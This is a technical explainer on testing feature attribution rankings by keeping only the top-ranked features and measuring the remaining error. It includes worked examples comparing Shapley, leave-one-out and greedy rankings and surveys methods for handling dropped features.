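# Testing Feature Attributions by Keeping Only the Top-Ranked Features and Measuring Error

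## What the test asks and where it came from

A feature attribution scores each input, or feature, of a predictive model by how much it matters to the model's prediction. For example, a model trained on past sales to estimate house prices might use floor area, number of bedrooms and garden size as features. If it estimates that a house is worth $395,000, an attribution might assign most of the credit for that estimate to floor area and less to the bedrooms and garden. Sorting the features by score gives a ranking.

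People often act on the ranking alone. A US lender that turns down a loan applicant must list the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one bank's proposal to pick those reasons by their attribution scores. Under that proposal, an applicant would get the wrong reasons if the wrong features were ranked highest.

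The inclusion test checks such a ranking by keeping only the top-ranked features, dropping the rest, and measuring the error that remains. Low error supports the ranking. A deletion test instead drops the top-ranked features and measures how much the predictions worsen, so a large decline supports the ranking. The features kept in an inclusion test are called the retained set, and k is their number. For example, if floor area and garden alone still give good price estimates, a ranking with those two on top does well at k = 2.

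### Why nobody checks the scores directly

Nobody has the correct feature attribution scores for a complex model, so a method's scores can't be checked against them. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) states that feature attribution has "no nontrivial objective ground truth". Its experiment therefore uses synthetic data, for which the researchers decide beforehand which features influence the outcome. They then see how high each method ranks those features.

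Planted answers are of limited help in checking attributions, because they describe the data, whereas attributions describe the model. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated a medical outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. When they made the relationship nonlinear, a linear model began to put weight on irrelevant features as well. An accurate attribution for that model would include those features, and would therefore score worse when compared with the planted answer.

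Human judgement has the same problem. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them, as Petsiuk, Das and Saenko pointed out in *RISE* (2018), so an attribution that highlights the grass can be correct and still score worse when compared with a person's outline of the cow. An odd-looking attribution might mean that the method has failed, or that the method works and the model is odd, and people can't tell which by looking at it. Researchers have relied on visual inspection anyway. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. People can give usable answers for very small models. Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 people to divide the credit for a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache,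 but each model in that study was a decision tree only two levels deep.

Attribution methods need to be checked because they contradict one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical order). They trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that users rarely see, especially about what it means for a feature to be absent, and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

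Prediction error, by contrast, is easy to measure. The inclusion test is appealing because it replaces the question of what the model really relies on, which nobody can answer, with the question of how well one can predict from the top-ranked features, which anybody with the data can answer. The two questions are related but different, and most of the test's difficulties come from that difference.

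### One ranking per prediction, or one for the whole dataset

A local attribution explains a single prediction, so each house gets its own ranking of features, while a global attribution explains the model's behaviour across a whole dataset and gives every house the same ranking. The two rankings can differ a lot. In a mortality model that Lundberg and colleagues studied, blood protein had little importance overall, but an abnormal level sharply raised the predicted risk of death for a few people. A global ranking puts blood protein low even for them.

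Averaging each feature's absolute local scores over the dataset gives a global ranking. The local scores can't be recovered from this ranking because averaging removes the differences between cases.

With a global ranking, the inclusion test keeps the same few columns in every row, so the tester can fit an ordinary new model to those columns. With local rankings, the test may keep floor area and garden for one house but bedrooms and garden for the next, so the tester needs a way to predict from a subset of features that varies from row to row. Published results are hard to interpret if readers can't tell which kind of ranking was tested.

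### Shapley values and leave-one-out importance

Work on this test often uses two ways of scoring features. Both start from a value function v(S), which is the prediction when only the features in the set S are available, minus the average prediction when none are. A feature's marginal contribution to S is the change in v from adding that feature to S.

Leave-one-out importance uses just one marginal contribution, the change when the feature joins all the others. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages the marginal contribution over every order in which the features could arrive. For d features, with N the full set, the Shapley value of feature i is

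$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The binomial term gives each set size the same total weight, no matter how many sets have that size. SHAP, the best-known family of attribution methods, applies this formula to model predictions.

The house makes the difference concrete. Suppose that the average estimate is 300,000 dollars. Floor area alone lifts it by 60,000 and bedrooms alone by 50,000, but together they lift it by only 70,000, because big houses tend to have more bedrooms. The garden adds 25,000 whatever else is available. The scores, in thousands of dollars, are then:

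| Feature | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 40 | 20 |
| Bedrooms | 30 | 10 |
| Garden | 25 | 25 |

Floor area adds 60 when it is included before the bedrooms and 20 when it is included after them, for an average of 40. The Shapley values sum to 95, the difference between this house's 395 and the average. Leave-one-out scores need not add up to that difference. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, note that the exact sum doesn't help rank the features, since doubling every score changes the sum but not the order.

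When the inclusion test is applied to this house at k = 1, the Shapley ranking keeps floor area and falls 35 short of the full prediction, while leave-one-out keeps the garden and falls 70 short. At k = 2, the Shapley ranking keeps floor area and bedrooms, which largely repeat each other, and falls 25 short, while leave-one-out keeps garden and floor area and falls only 10 short. Which ranking does better depends on how many features the tester keeps, which is a good reason to compare them over a range of k values before trusting the result at any single k.

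Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm that avoids this exponential growth for tree models. For images, computing exact values is infeasible, so researchers can't check approximate methods against them and use inclusion and deletion tests instead.

### From damaged pictures to Inclusion MSE

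Tests that delete the top-ranked features came before tests that keep only those features. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) traces the idea to "pixel flipping", a procedure for changing the most relevant pixels of handwritten digits to see how the classifier responded. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended it to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They replaced small patches of an image with random noise, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how far the classifier's score for its predicted class fell. One hundred patches covered about 16 percent of the image. They averaged the fall over all the steps and over 5,040 images from each of three collections, and called the result the area over the perturbation curve.

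Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backwards through the network to the pixels, did the most damage on all three collections. On one collection, maps built from the network's gradients did less damage than a random patch order, a failure that would have looked like just a low score without the random baseline.

In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues added the opposite test, which restores pixels instead of removing them, and gave the two tests their usual names, deletion and insertion. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as important pixels are removed, and lower is better. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the important pixels first. Its score is the area under the rising probability curve, and higher is better.

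A year later, Lundberg and colleagues applied the idea to tree models on tabular data. Eighteen of their 21 benchmark measures keep or remove features, using three ways to hide the removed ones. "Keep positive" keeps the features that increase the output and measures the output. "Keep absolute" keeps the features with the largest scores of either sign and measures the model's accuracy, so it is effectively an inclusion test under another name. They considered retraining the model on the remaining features but decided against it, arguing that the results can be misleading in certain situations.

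Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "inclusion" in *FastSHAP*. They recorded the class that the original model chose for each of 1,000 images, then plotted how often a prediction from the retained pixels alone matched that choice. The predictions came from a surrogate, a single model trained on randomly masked inputs so that it can handle any subset of pixels. Several of the same researchers had introduced this kind of evaluation model earlier that year in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021). By using it, they did not have to train a new model for every set of features.

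Kwon and Zou extended the test to regression, where the model predicts a quantity such as a price, and labelled their plots "Inclusion MSE". This is the mean squared error against the true labels as features are added from the top of the ranking. They also plotted the prediction recovery error, which is the gap between the full model's output and the output recovered from the retained features. The two errors differ when the model is wrong. If the model overestimates a house's price by $40,000, a retained set that exactly reproduces that estimate has zero recovery error but is still $40,000 above the sale price.

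Researchers who proposed these measures often used them to test their own attribution methods. Petsiuk, Lundberg, Jethani and Kwon each introduced a measure and an attribution method in the same paper, and several of Samek's co-authors had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers' own methods usually scored best. Kwon and Zou also tuned theirs to minimise the area under the recovery error curve, so it was almost guaranteed to do best on that curve. This doesn't make the measures bad, but a method's success on a measure designed by its own inventors is weaker evidence than success on someone else's.

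Researchers have not settled on a standard since. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adapts the same family of tests to language models, where the features are words or pieces of words. Shanklin and colleagues prove that two popular measures for text, sufficiency (which keeps the top-ranked words) and comprehensiveness (which deletes them), can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

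### Insertion is not inclusion

Insertion and inclusion tests both add features from the top of a ranking. An insertion test measures how much the model's output rises, while an inclusion test measures error, or agreement with the full model.

Suppose a garden adds 50,000 dollars to a house's price and a motorway next door subtracts 50,000, so the full model outputs the average price of 300,000. If we keep only the garden, the output rises to 350,000. This is an excellent result on a test that rewards high output, but an error of 50,000 on a test that measures error. The two tests give more similar results in classification, though they can still differ. For example, a rise in the winning class's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 raises an insertion curve but doesn't change the agreement rate.

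| Name in the paper | Source | What the tester reads while keeping top features |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Petsiuk and colleagues | Probability of the chosen class |
| Keep positive | Lundberg and colleagues | Model output |
| Keep absolute | Lundberg and colleagues | Accuracy |
| Inclusion AUC | Jethani and colleagues | Agreement with the full model's class |
| Prediction recovery error | Kwon and Zou | Gap to the full model's output |
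| Inclusion MSE | Kwon and Zou | Squared error against true labels |

Papers use these names inconsistently, so the label on a plot's vertical axis is a better guide to what was measured than the plot's title. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), for example, the "insertion" scores are based on accuracy. "Inclusion AUC" is more confusing because AUC can refer to two different areas. Jethani and colleagues use it for the area under the curve of agreement rates. Kwon and Zou credit the name to Jethani, but each point on their curve is already an area under a receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes. Their scores are therefore not comparable with the FastSHAP figures. Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, avoid this confusion by reporting both kinds of test under separate abbreviations,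 IncAUC for agreement with the original prediction and iAUC for the model's output.

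## Computing the score step by step

An inclusion test requires a trained model, a ranking to check, and test cases not used in training. The procedure has six steps.

1. Score the features and sort them, most important first. A global attribution needs one sort, and a local one needs a new sort for every test case. Fix a rule for ties in advance.
2. Keep the top k features, starting with k = 1.
3. Predict each test case from those k features alone.
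4. Measure the error of each prediction and average it over the test cases.
5. Repeat for every k up to d, the total number of features, and plot the errors against k. This plot is the inclusion curve.
6. Reduce the curve to one number, either the area under it or its height at a single k.

Step 3 is the hardest because a model trained on d features usually can't run on fewer. The tester can replace the missing features with their averages, train a surrogate or refit the model, and these methods give somewhat different results. This problem doesn't arise in the theory, which uses an idealised prediction.

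### Two kinds of error

Let f be the model, X the features, Y the true label and S the retained set. The idealised prediction from S is

$$g_S(x_S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

g_S is the average of the model's outputs over all cases that share the retained values. If we keep only the floor area of a 120-square-metre house, g_S is the model's average estimate for houses of 120 square metres. Those houses tend to have similar numbers of bedrooms, so the average already includes part of the effect of bedroom count.

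Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, prove that no other function of the retained features comes closer to f in squared error. For any rival prediction h that uses the same features,

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-h)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(f-g_S)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(g_S-h)^2]$$

The first term on the right is the loss from dropping features, and it is the same for every h. The second term is the loss from predicting badly with the remaining features. A tester who uses a crude substitute for g_S measures both together and may blame the ranking for error that comes from the second.

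In this notation, the squared prediction recovery error is E[(f − g_S)²] and Inclusion MSE is E[(Y − g_S)²].

Kwon and Zou use absolute error for their summary of the recovery curve. They call it AUP, for area under the prediction recovery error curve. For one test case x, with S_k(x) the k features that have the largest scores for that case, it is

$$\mathrm{AUP}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left|f(x)-g_{S_k(x)}(x)\right|$$

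This definition has a slight mismatch, since it measures absolute error, which the median minimises, but g_S is an average, which minimises squared error. The average and the median are equal when the distribution is symmetric, but house prices, for example, are usually skewed.

### An example with three features

Suppose a model has three features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and all jointly normal. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, so they carry much the same information. X3 is independent of both. The model is

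$$f = X_1 + X_2 + 1.2\,X_3$$

The model's output has variance 1 + 1 + 2(0.9) + 1.44 = 5.24. With no features, the best prediction is the average output, 0, so the mean squared error equals this variance.

If we keep X1 alone, the best guess for X2 is 0.9 X1, so g_S is 1.9 X1. The part of X2 that X1 can't predict has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the X3 term has variance 1.44, so the error is 0.19 + 1.44 = 1.63. We compute the other entries the same way.

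| Retained set | Best prediction | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.24 |
| {1} | 1.9 X1 | 1.63 |
| {2} | 1.9 X2 | 1.63 |
| {3} | 1.2 X3 | 3.80 |
| {1, 2} | X1 + X2 | 1.44 |
| {1, 3} | 1.9 X1 + 1.2 X3 | 0.19 |
| {2, 3} | 1.9 X2 + 1.2 X3 | 0.19 |
| {1, 2, 3} | f | 0 |

Now we need some rankings to test. All three below are global, so every case gets the same order.

The Shapley ranking divides up the reduction in squared error. X1 comes before X2 in half of all possible orders, and in those it cuts the error by 3.61 (from 5.24 to 1.63, or from 3.80 to 0.19 if X3 is already included). In the other half it comes after X2 and cuts the error by only 0.19, so its average is 1.90. X2 gets 1.90 by the same argument. X3 cuts the error by 1.44 wherever it comes in the order, so its score is 1.44, and the three scores sum to 5.24.

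Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give a general formula for this kind of model. For two correlated features with unit variances, weights β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ, the first feature's score is

$$\beta_1^2+\rho\,\beta_1\beta_2+\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\left(\beta_2^2-\beta_1^2\right)$$

When both weights equal 1, the last term is zero, which leaves 1 + 0.9 = 1.90. Dividing the scores by the total variance gives shares of about 36, 36 and 27 percent.

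Leave-one-out importance, measured here in squared error, is 0.19 for X1, 0.19 for X2 and 1.44 for X3, so X3 ranks first. Greedy forward selection, a third method, starts with no features and at each step adds the one that lowers the error most. It picks X1 first (tied with X2), then X3, then X2.

| Ranking | Order | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1, 3, 2 | 1.63 | 0.19 | 0 | 1.82 |
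| Shapley | 1, 2, 3 | 1.63 | 1.44 | 0 | 3.07 |
| Leave-one-out | 3, 1, 2 | 3.80 | 0.19 | 0 | 3.99 |
| Average of all six orders | | 2.35 | 0.61 | 0 | 2.96 |

The last row is the expected result of shuffling the features at random, which Sarpong and Commey draw as the reference on their insertion and deletion plots. The Shapley ranking does slightly worse than that because its top two features carry mostly the same information, as with the house at k = 2. The scores are still correct, since X1 and X2 together account for 3.80 of the variance and split it evenly.

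This can happen even without correlation. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, construct a case in which three features add 3, 2 and 1 to the model's output when each changes alone, but the first two partly cancel when both change. If the cancellation is 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. On an insertion test, where a larger area is better, the Shapley order scores 11, and swapping the last two features raises the score to 11.5. They don't conclude that either measure is wrong. For each feature, the area uses only one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages, the one the feature makes when added to those ranked above it.

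### Reducing the curve to one number

Papers compute the area in slightly different ways. Kwon and Zou add up the errors from k = 1 to d. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, divide the sum by d, which makes it an average over k. Others join the points with straight lines and measure the area underneath, which also includes the error at k = 0.

None of this changes which ranking scores better. Every ranking starts with no features and ends with all of them, so the curve's two endpoints are the same for every order, as Hama and colleagues point out for insertion curves. The straight-line area therefore differs from the plain sum by a constant. In the three-feature example, the constant is half of 5.24, or 2.62, and adding it turns 1.82 and 3.07 into 4.44 and 5.69.

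The percentage difference between rankings does depend on the formula, though. The greedy ranking's sum is 41 percent lower than the Shapley ranking's, but its straight-line area is only 22 percent lower. A claim that one method "reduces the area by 40 percent" therefore means little unless the paper also gives the formula.

The choice between squared and absolute error matters more, since it can change the winner. All the errors in the example follow a normal distribution, so the average absolute error is about 0.80 times the square root of the squared error. If we apply this to each entry and add up again, we get:

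| Ranking | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.82 | 1.37 |
| Shapley | 3.07 | 1.98 |
| Leave-one-out | 3.99 | 1.90 |

Leave-one-out is clearly worse than Shapley on squared error and slightly better on absolute error. It has one large error, at k = 1, and squaring gives large errors more weight. Kwon and Zou's two regression plots also use different measures, absolute error for recovery and squared error for Inclusion MSE, so they could disagree because of the measure rather than the labels.

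#### Reading the curve at a single k

Some researchers keep a fixed share of the features instead of computing the area. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2025) did this with a neural network that estimates two cosmological quantities from maps of how matter is spread across the universe. They kept the 20 percent of map patches that each attribution method scored highest and measured the squared error against the true values. Of the ten attribution methods, SHAP had the lowest error, at 0.028. LIME had an error of 0.049, and the full model had 0.009.

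Their own method scored 0.025, but that score isn't directly comparable with the others. The method combines predictions from up to 20 groups of patches, each covering 20 percent of the map, so it can use more of the map than the other methods can.

A single k is easy to explain, and it suits a user who will look at only that many features. But it hides how the rankings compare at other values of k. In the three-feature example, greedy and Shapley tie at k = 1, while greedy and leave-one-out tie at k = 2. Someone who reported only k = 2 would conclude that no ranking could beat leave-one-out.

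According to Møller and colleagues, if the best feature set of each size contains the best set of the size below, then one ranking is best at every k and also has the best area. The example meets this condition because the best single feature, X1, belongs to the best pair, {1, 3}. If the best pair left out the best single feature, no ranking could be best at both k = 1 and k = 2.

#### When there are too many values of k

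A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, and running the model once for each k would take far too long. Møller and colleagues instead average the curve's height over a random sample of k values. This estimate is correct on average, and they bound its likely error. For a curve that stays between 0 and 1, their bound implies that 185 random values of k are enough to get within 0.1 of the true average for one image with 95 percent probability, regardless of the image's size.

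An error of 0.1 is still large if two methods differ by 0.02. Averaging over many images and using the same values of k for every method both reduce the error.

### Ranking by magnitude or by signed score

Local scores can be negative, as with the motorway that took $50,000 off a house's price. The tester has to decide whether such a feature belongs near the top or at the bottom of the ranking.

Kwon and Zou rank features by absolute value, so the motorway goes near the top. Hama and colleagues use an insertion test, so they rank by signed score, from the features that raise the output most to those that lower it most.

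For example, suppose the inputs to the three-feature model are X1 = 1, X2 = 1 and X3 = −2. Its output is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and the local Shapley values are 1.0, 1.0 and −2.4.

| Ranked by | Order | Predictions at k = 1, 2, 3 | AUP | Sum of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 3, 1, 2 | −2.4, −0.5, −0.4 | 2.1 | −3.3 |
| Signed score | 1, 2, 3 | 1.9, 2.0, −0.4 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Ranking features by magnitude gives less than half the recovery error of ranking them by signed score, but ranking by signed score gives much higher outputs, which score better on an insertion test. Both rows use the same attribution, so when a paper sorts by signed score and then measures error, the extra error comes from the sorting rule.

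Global scores, such as the 1.90, 1.90 and 1.44 above, should instead be sorted with their signs kept. They measure how much a feature improves the predictions, so a negative score means that the feature makes them worse, and sorting by magnitude would move the most harmful features towards the top. Covert and colleagues show that such scores can't be negative when the model is optimal, but real models aren't, and some pixels in their tests on handwritten digits got negative scores from the simpler importance measures.

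### What changes when the true labels come in

So far the example has used only the model's own output. True labels also contain noise that no feature can predict, since two identical houses can sell for different prices.

Suppose first that f is the true regression function, meaning that f(x) is the average label among all cases with features x. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-g_S)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(f-g_S)^2]$$

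To see why, write Y − g_S as (Y − f) + (f − g_S) and square it. The cross term is 2(Y − f)(f − g_S). For any given features, f − g_S is fixed and Y − f averages to zero, so the cross term also averages to zero. The average squared error is therefore the noise plus the squared recovery error. Covert and colleagues derive the matching result for the best model, whose remaining error is the average variance of the label given the retained features.

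The argument also holds when each case has its own retained set, as long as the ranking doesn't use the label. Some attributions do use it. For example, SHAP can explain the model's loss on a case instead of its output, and computing the loss requires the label.

If the labels in the example have noise of variance 1, every entry in the table of errors rises by 1. The sums over three values of k rise by 3, to 4.82 for greedy, 6.07 for Shapley and 6.99 for leave-one-out. The order stays the same, but greedy's sum is now only 21 percent lower than Shapley's, down from 41 percent without noise. On a very noisy dataset, a good ranking and a poor one can have nearly the same Inclusion MSE. Subtracting the full model's error from every point removes the noise, as long as f is the true regression function.

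#### When the model is wrong

A trained model is never exactly the true regression function. Call the true one m. Inclusion MSE then splits into

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-g_S)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(Y-m)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(m-g_S)^2]$$

The second term is now the distance from the truth to g_S, which is still an average of the model's outputs. If the model is wrong about a feature, dropping that feature can bring the prediction closer to the truth.

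Say that X3 has no effect on the label at all, so m = X1 + X2, and the model has learned its weight of 1.2 by mistake. The recovery errors don't change, since they depend only on the model. Inclusion MSE, again with noise of variance 1, changes a great deal:

| Order | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Inclusion MSE, summed | Recovery error, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 2.44 | 4.63 | 3.07 |
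| 1, 3, 2 | 1.19 | 2.63 | 2.44 | 6.26 | 1.82 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6.24 | 2.63 | 2.44 | 11.31 | 3.99 |

The Shapley order now scores better than the greedy order because it leaves the bad feature, X3, until last. But the model relies on X3, so a ranking meant to show what drives its predictions should place X3 early. Recovery error is therefore the better measure of how well a ranking describes the model. Inclusion MSE is more useful for deciding which features are worth collecting, though the score still depends on the existing model, including its mistakes.

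In the first row of the table, the error also rises from 1.00 to 2.44 when the last feature is added. This can't happen when f is the true regression function and g_S is exact, because extra information then never raises the expected error.

Error seems to have risen as features were added in one of Kwon and Zou's experiments. Their airfoil dataset had five real features, to which they added ten artificial ones that were related to the real features but had no direct link to the label. Their method reached an Inclusion MSE of 0.53 with ten features, and they report that the Shapley ranking did not get that low at any k. With all 15 features, both rankings keep the same set and so have the same error. That error was therefore above 0.53, which means their method's error must have risen after k = 10. Kwon and Zou attribute the gap between the methods to the Shapley ranking's poor order. The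 order does matter, but the rise also shows that predictions from all 15 features were worse than those from a well-chosen ten, which is a fault in the model or in the surrogate used for g_S. Part of their method's advantage on this dataset may come from giving low ranks to features that the predictor handled badly.

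## Choosing what happens to the dropped features

The ideal prediction from a set of retained features is g_S, the model's average output given their values. Nobody can compute g_S exactly for real data, so testers mostly choose among five substitutes.

| Option | What the tester does | Cost | What a low error means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filling | Gives the existing model the average of each dropped feature | One prediction per case and k | The model gets close to its full output with the other inputs held at their averages |
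| Resampling | Fills the gaps from random training rows and averages the predictions | About 100 predictions per case and k | The same, with the other inputs varying at random |
| Conditional imputation | Fills the gaps with values that fit the retained ones and averages the predictions | As for resampling, plus a model of how the features go together | The retained values predict the model's output |
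| Surrogate model | Trains one new model on randomly masked inputs | One training run | The same, apart from the surrogate's own mistakes |
| Refitting | Trains a new model for each retained set | One training run per k and ranking | The retained values predict the label, whatever the existing model does |

### Mean filling and resampling

Mean filling is the quickest option. In the three-feature example, where f = X1 + X2 + 1.2 X3 and every mean is 0, this removes the dropped terms from the formula. If we keep only X1, the prediction is X1 instead of 1.9 X1. The error is the variance of X2 + 1.2 X3, which is 1 + 1.44 = 2.44.

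| Retained set | Error with mean filling | Error with g_S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | 2.44 | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| {3} | 3.80 | 3.80 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The two methods differ only when the retained set contains one of the correlated features without the other. A high X1 means X2 is probably high too, but mean filling still sets X2 to its average. The prediction therefore misses 0.9 X1, which has variance 0.81. This extra error comes from predicting badly with the retained features, not from the ranking.

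The treatment of dropped features still affects how the rankings compare. With mean filling, the errors summed over k are 3.44 for the greedy order, 3.88 for Shapley and 4.80 for leave-one-out, with an average of 4.04 over all six orders. The Shapley ranking is therefore slightly better than a random order, whereas under g_S it was slightly worse. Greedy's total error is 11 percent lower than Shapley's, compared with 41 percent lower under g_S. Adding X2 after X1 now cuts the error by 1.00 instead of 0.19, so putting two redundant features on top adds less to a ranking's total error.

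In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that mean filling gives the same answer as g_S if the features are independent and the model is linear. The features in the example are not independent. If the model is not linear, and its output is, say, X2 squared, then filling X2 with its mean gives an output of 0, although the model's average output is 1.

Resampling removes the need for a linear model. Lundberg and colleagues replaced the dropped features with values from a random training row, repeated this 100 times and averaged the outputs. Averaging before measuring the error is important. With X1 retained in the example, a single random row gives an error of 4.88, twice the 2.44 of mean filling, because the borrowed values add as much variance as the missing ones do. Averaging the outputs over 100 rows reduces the error to 2.46.

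Both methods can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a 30-square-metre flat with three bedrooms. This problem is called distribution shift. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a patient with anaemia whose red blood cell level is normal. Training did not determine how the model should respond to such a patient, so its output is partly arbitrary.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, used outlier detectors to measure how filling in dropped features from random rows distorts Shapley values. Their synthetic data had 20 features that normally agree with one another, and in an outlier the first five disagree with the rest. Filling from random rows combined values that disagreed, so the detectors flagged outliers that the filling had created. The resulting Shapley values failed to rank the five responsible features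 highest in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. An inclusion test that fills in dropped features the same way gives the detectors the same artificial outliers.

### Conditional imputation

Conditional imputation keeps the existing model but replaces the dropped features with plausible values. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a simple version. For each case, the tester finds the training rows closest to it on the retained features, copies their values for the dropped features, and averages the model's predictions. For example, a 120-square-metre house whose bedroom count was dropped gets the bedroom counts of houses of about 120 square metres.

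This works well when few features are retained and there are many rows. With 30 retained features, even the closest row may be quite different. Lundberg and colleagues instead assumed that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution and filled each gap with the most likely value given the retained features. In the three-feature example, this recovers g_S exactly because the data are normal and the model is linear. With a curved model, a single best guess isn't enough, for the same reason that mean filling failed on X2 squared.

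Lundberg and colleagues also warn that imputation encourages attribution methods to credit correlated features. Suppose that a model's output is just X1 and we keep only X2. With imputation, the prediction is 0.9 X2 and the error is 0.19. With mean filling, the prediction is 0 and the error is 1, the same as with no features. A ranking that puts X2 first therefore does well when the test uses imputation, even though the model doesn't use X2.

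### A surrogate trained on random masks

A surrogate makes it unnecessary to model how the features go together. The tester hides a random set of features in each training case and trains a new model g to reproduce the original model's output from the rest. Let M be a vector with 1 for each retained feature and 0 for each hidden one, and let X ⊙ M be the input with the hidden values set to zero. The training objective is

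$$\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_M\,\mathbb{E}_X\left[\big(f(X)-g(X\odot M,\,M)\big)^2\right]$$

The best possible g is g_S. Because the tester draws the masks independently of the cases, the objective is a weighted sum of squared errors, one for each mask, that can be minimized separately. For a given mask, g predicts f from the retained features alone, and g_S does that with the smallest squared error.

Classifiers output probabilities, so they need a different measure of distance. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

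$$\min_q\;\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_X\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid X)\,\|\,q(y\mid X_S)\big)\right]$$

The only part of this divergence that depends on q is −Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x_S), summed over the classes y. Averaging it over all cases that share x_S replaces p(y | x) with p(y | x_S). The result is smallest when q(y | x_S) equals p(y | x_S), so the best surrogate outputs the conditional distribution of the label given the retained features.

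The first objective above targets the existing model's output, and the second targets the true label. A surrogate trained on the model's outputs estimates g_S and suits prediction recovery error. A surrogate trained on labels estimates how well anyone could predict from the retained features, so it is closer to refitting. Papers call both "surrogates", so readers need to check which target the researchers used.

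#### Training details that change the result

If the tester tosses a coin to decide whether to hide each feature, nearly every mask hides about half of them. With 100 features, the chance of retaining ten or fewer is below one in a quadrillion, so the surrogate is almost never trained on the small sets that matter most in an inclusion test. Covert and colleagues instead pick the number of retained features at random, with every number equally likely, and then pick the features. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides each feature with that probability, which also makes every number equally likely. It also adds cases with every feature hidden (5 percent) or none hidden (15 percent), and doubles the maximum training time.

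The masks must not depend on the case, or the mask itself could reveal the answer.

The surrogate also has to distinguish a hidden value from a real zero. Frye and colleagues mark hidden features with a value that never occurs in the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) sets them to zero and adds the mask as extra input columns, as in the first objective above. Covert and colleagues tried both methods on census data and found adding the mask brought the surrogate closer to the original model.

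#### Checking the surrogate

To see how good surrogates are, Covert and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 census features, then compared explanations of the predictions for 256 people. The surrogate's explanations were closer to those from the separate models than those from mean filling or resampling were, but the surrogate also made occasional large errors. An average over many test cases would hide most of these errors.

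Low training error doesn't rule out such mistakes. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) reports that it can stay low even after someone tampers with the training objective. A better check is to choose a few retained sets, train a dedicated model for each one on the original model's outputs, and compare its predictions with the surrogate's. The end of the inclusion curve, where all features are retained, provides another check without extra work. The recovery error should be zero there, so any error comes from the surrogate.

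### Refitting, for global and local rankings

With a global ranking, the tester deletes the dropped columns and trains a new model on the rest. With ten features, this takes at most ten training runs per ranking, and two rankings that keep the same set can share a run.

Local rankings make this much harder because each row keeps different features, so the tester can't delete whole columns. The usual solution, keep-and-retrain, is to compute an attribution for every training and test row, blank out the low-ranked cells, and train a new model on the resulting table. Each attribution method blanks different cells, so each needs its own training runs at every k. The new model can also learn from the pattern of blanks, which may give away the label.

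The computation needed for retraining adds up quickly for images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), the deletion counterpart of keep-and-retrain. They tested 18 attribution methods on three collections of photographs. For each method and level of removal, they trained five networks because two training runs on the same data give slightly different results. Some later tests fine-tune the existing network instead. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), another test, ROAD, replaced retraining with imputation because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class.

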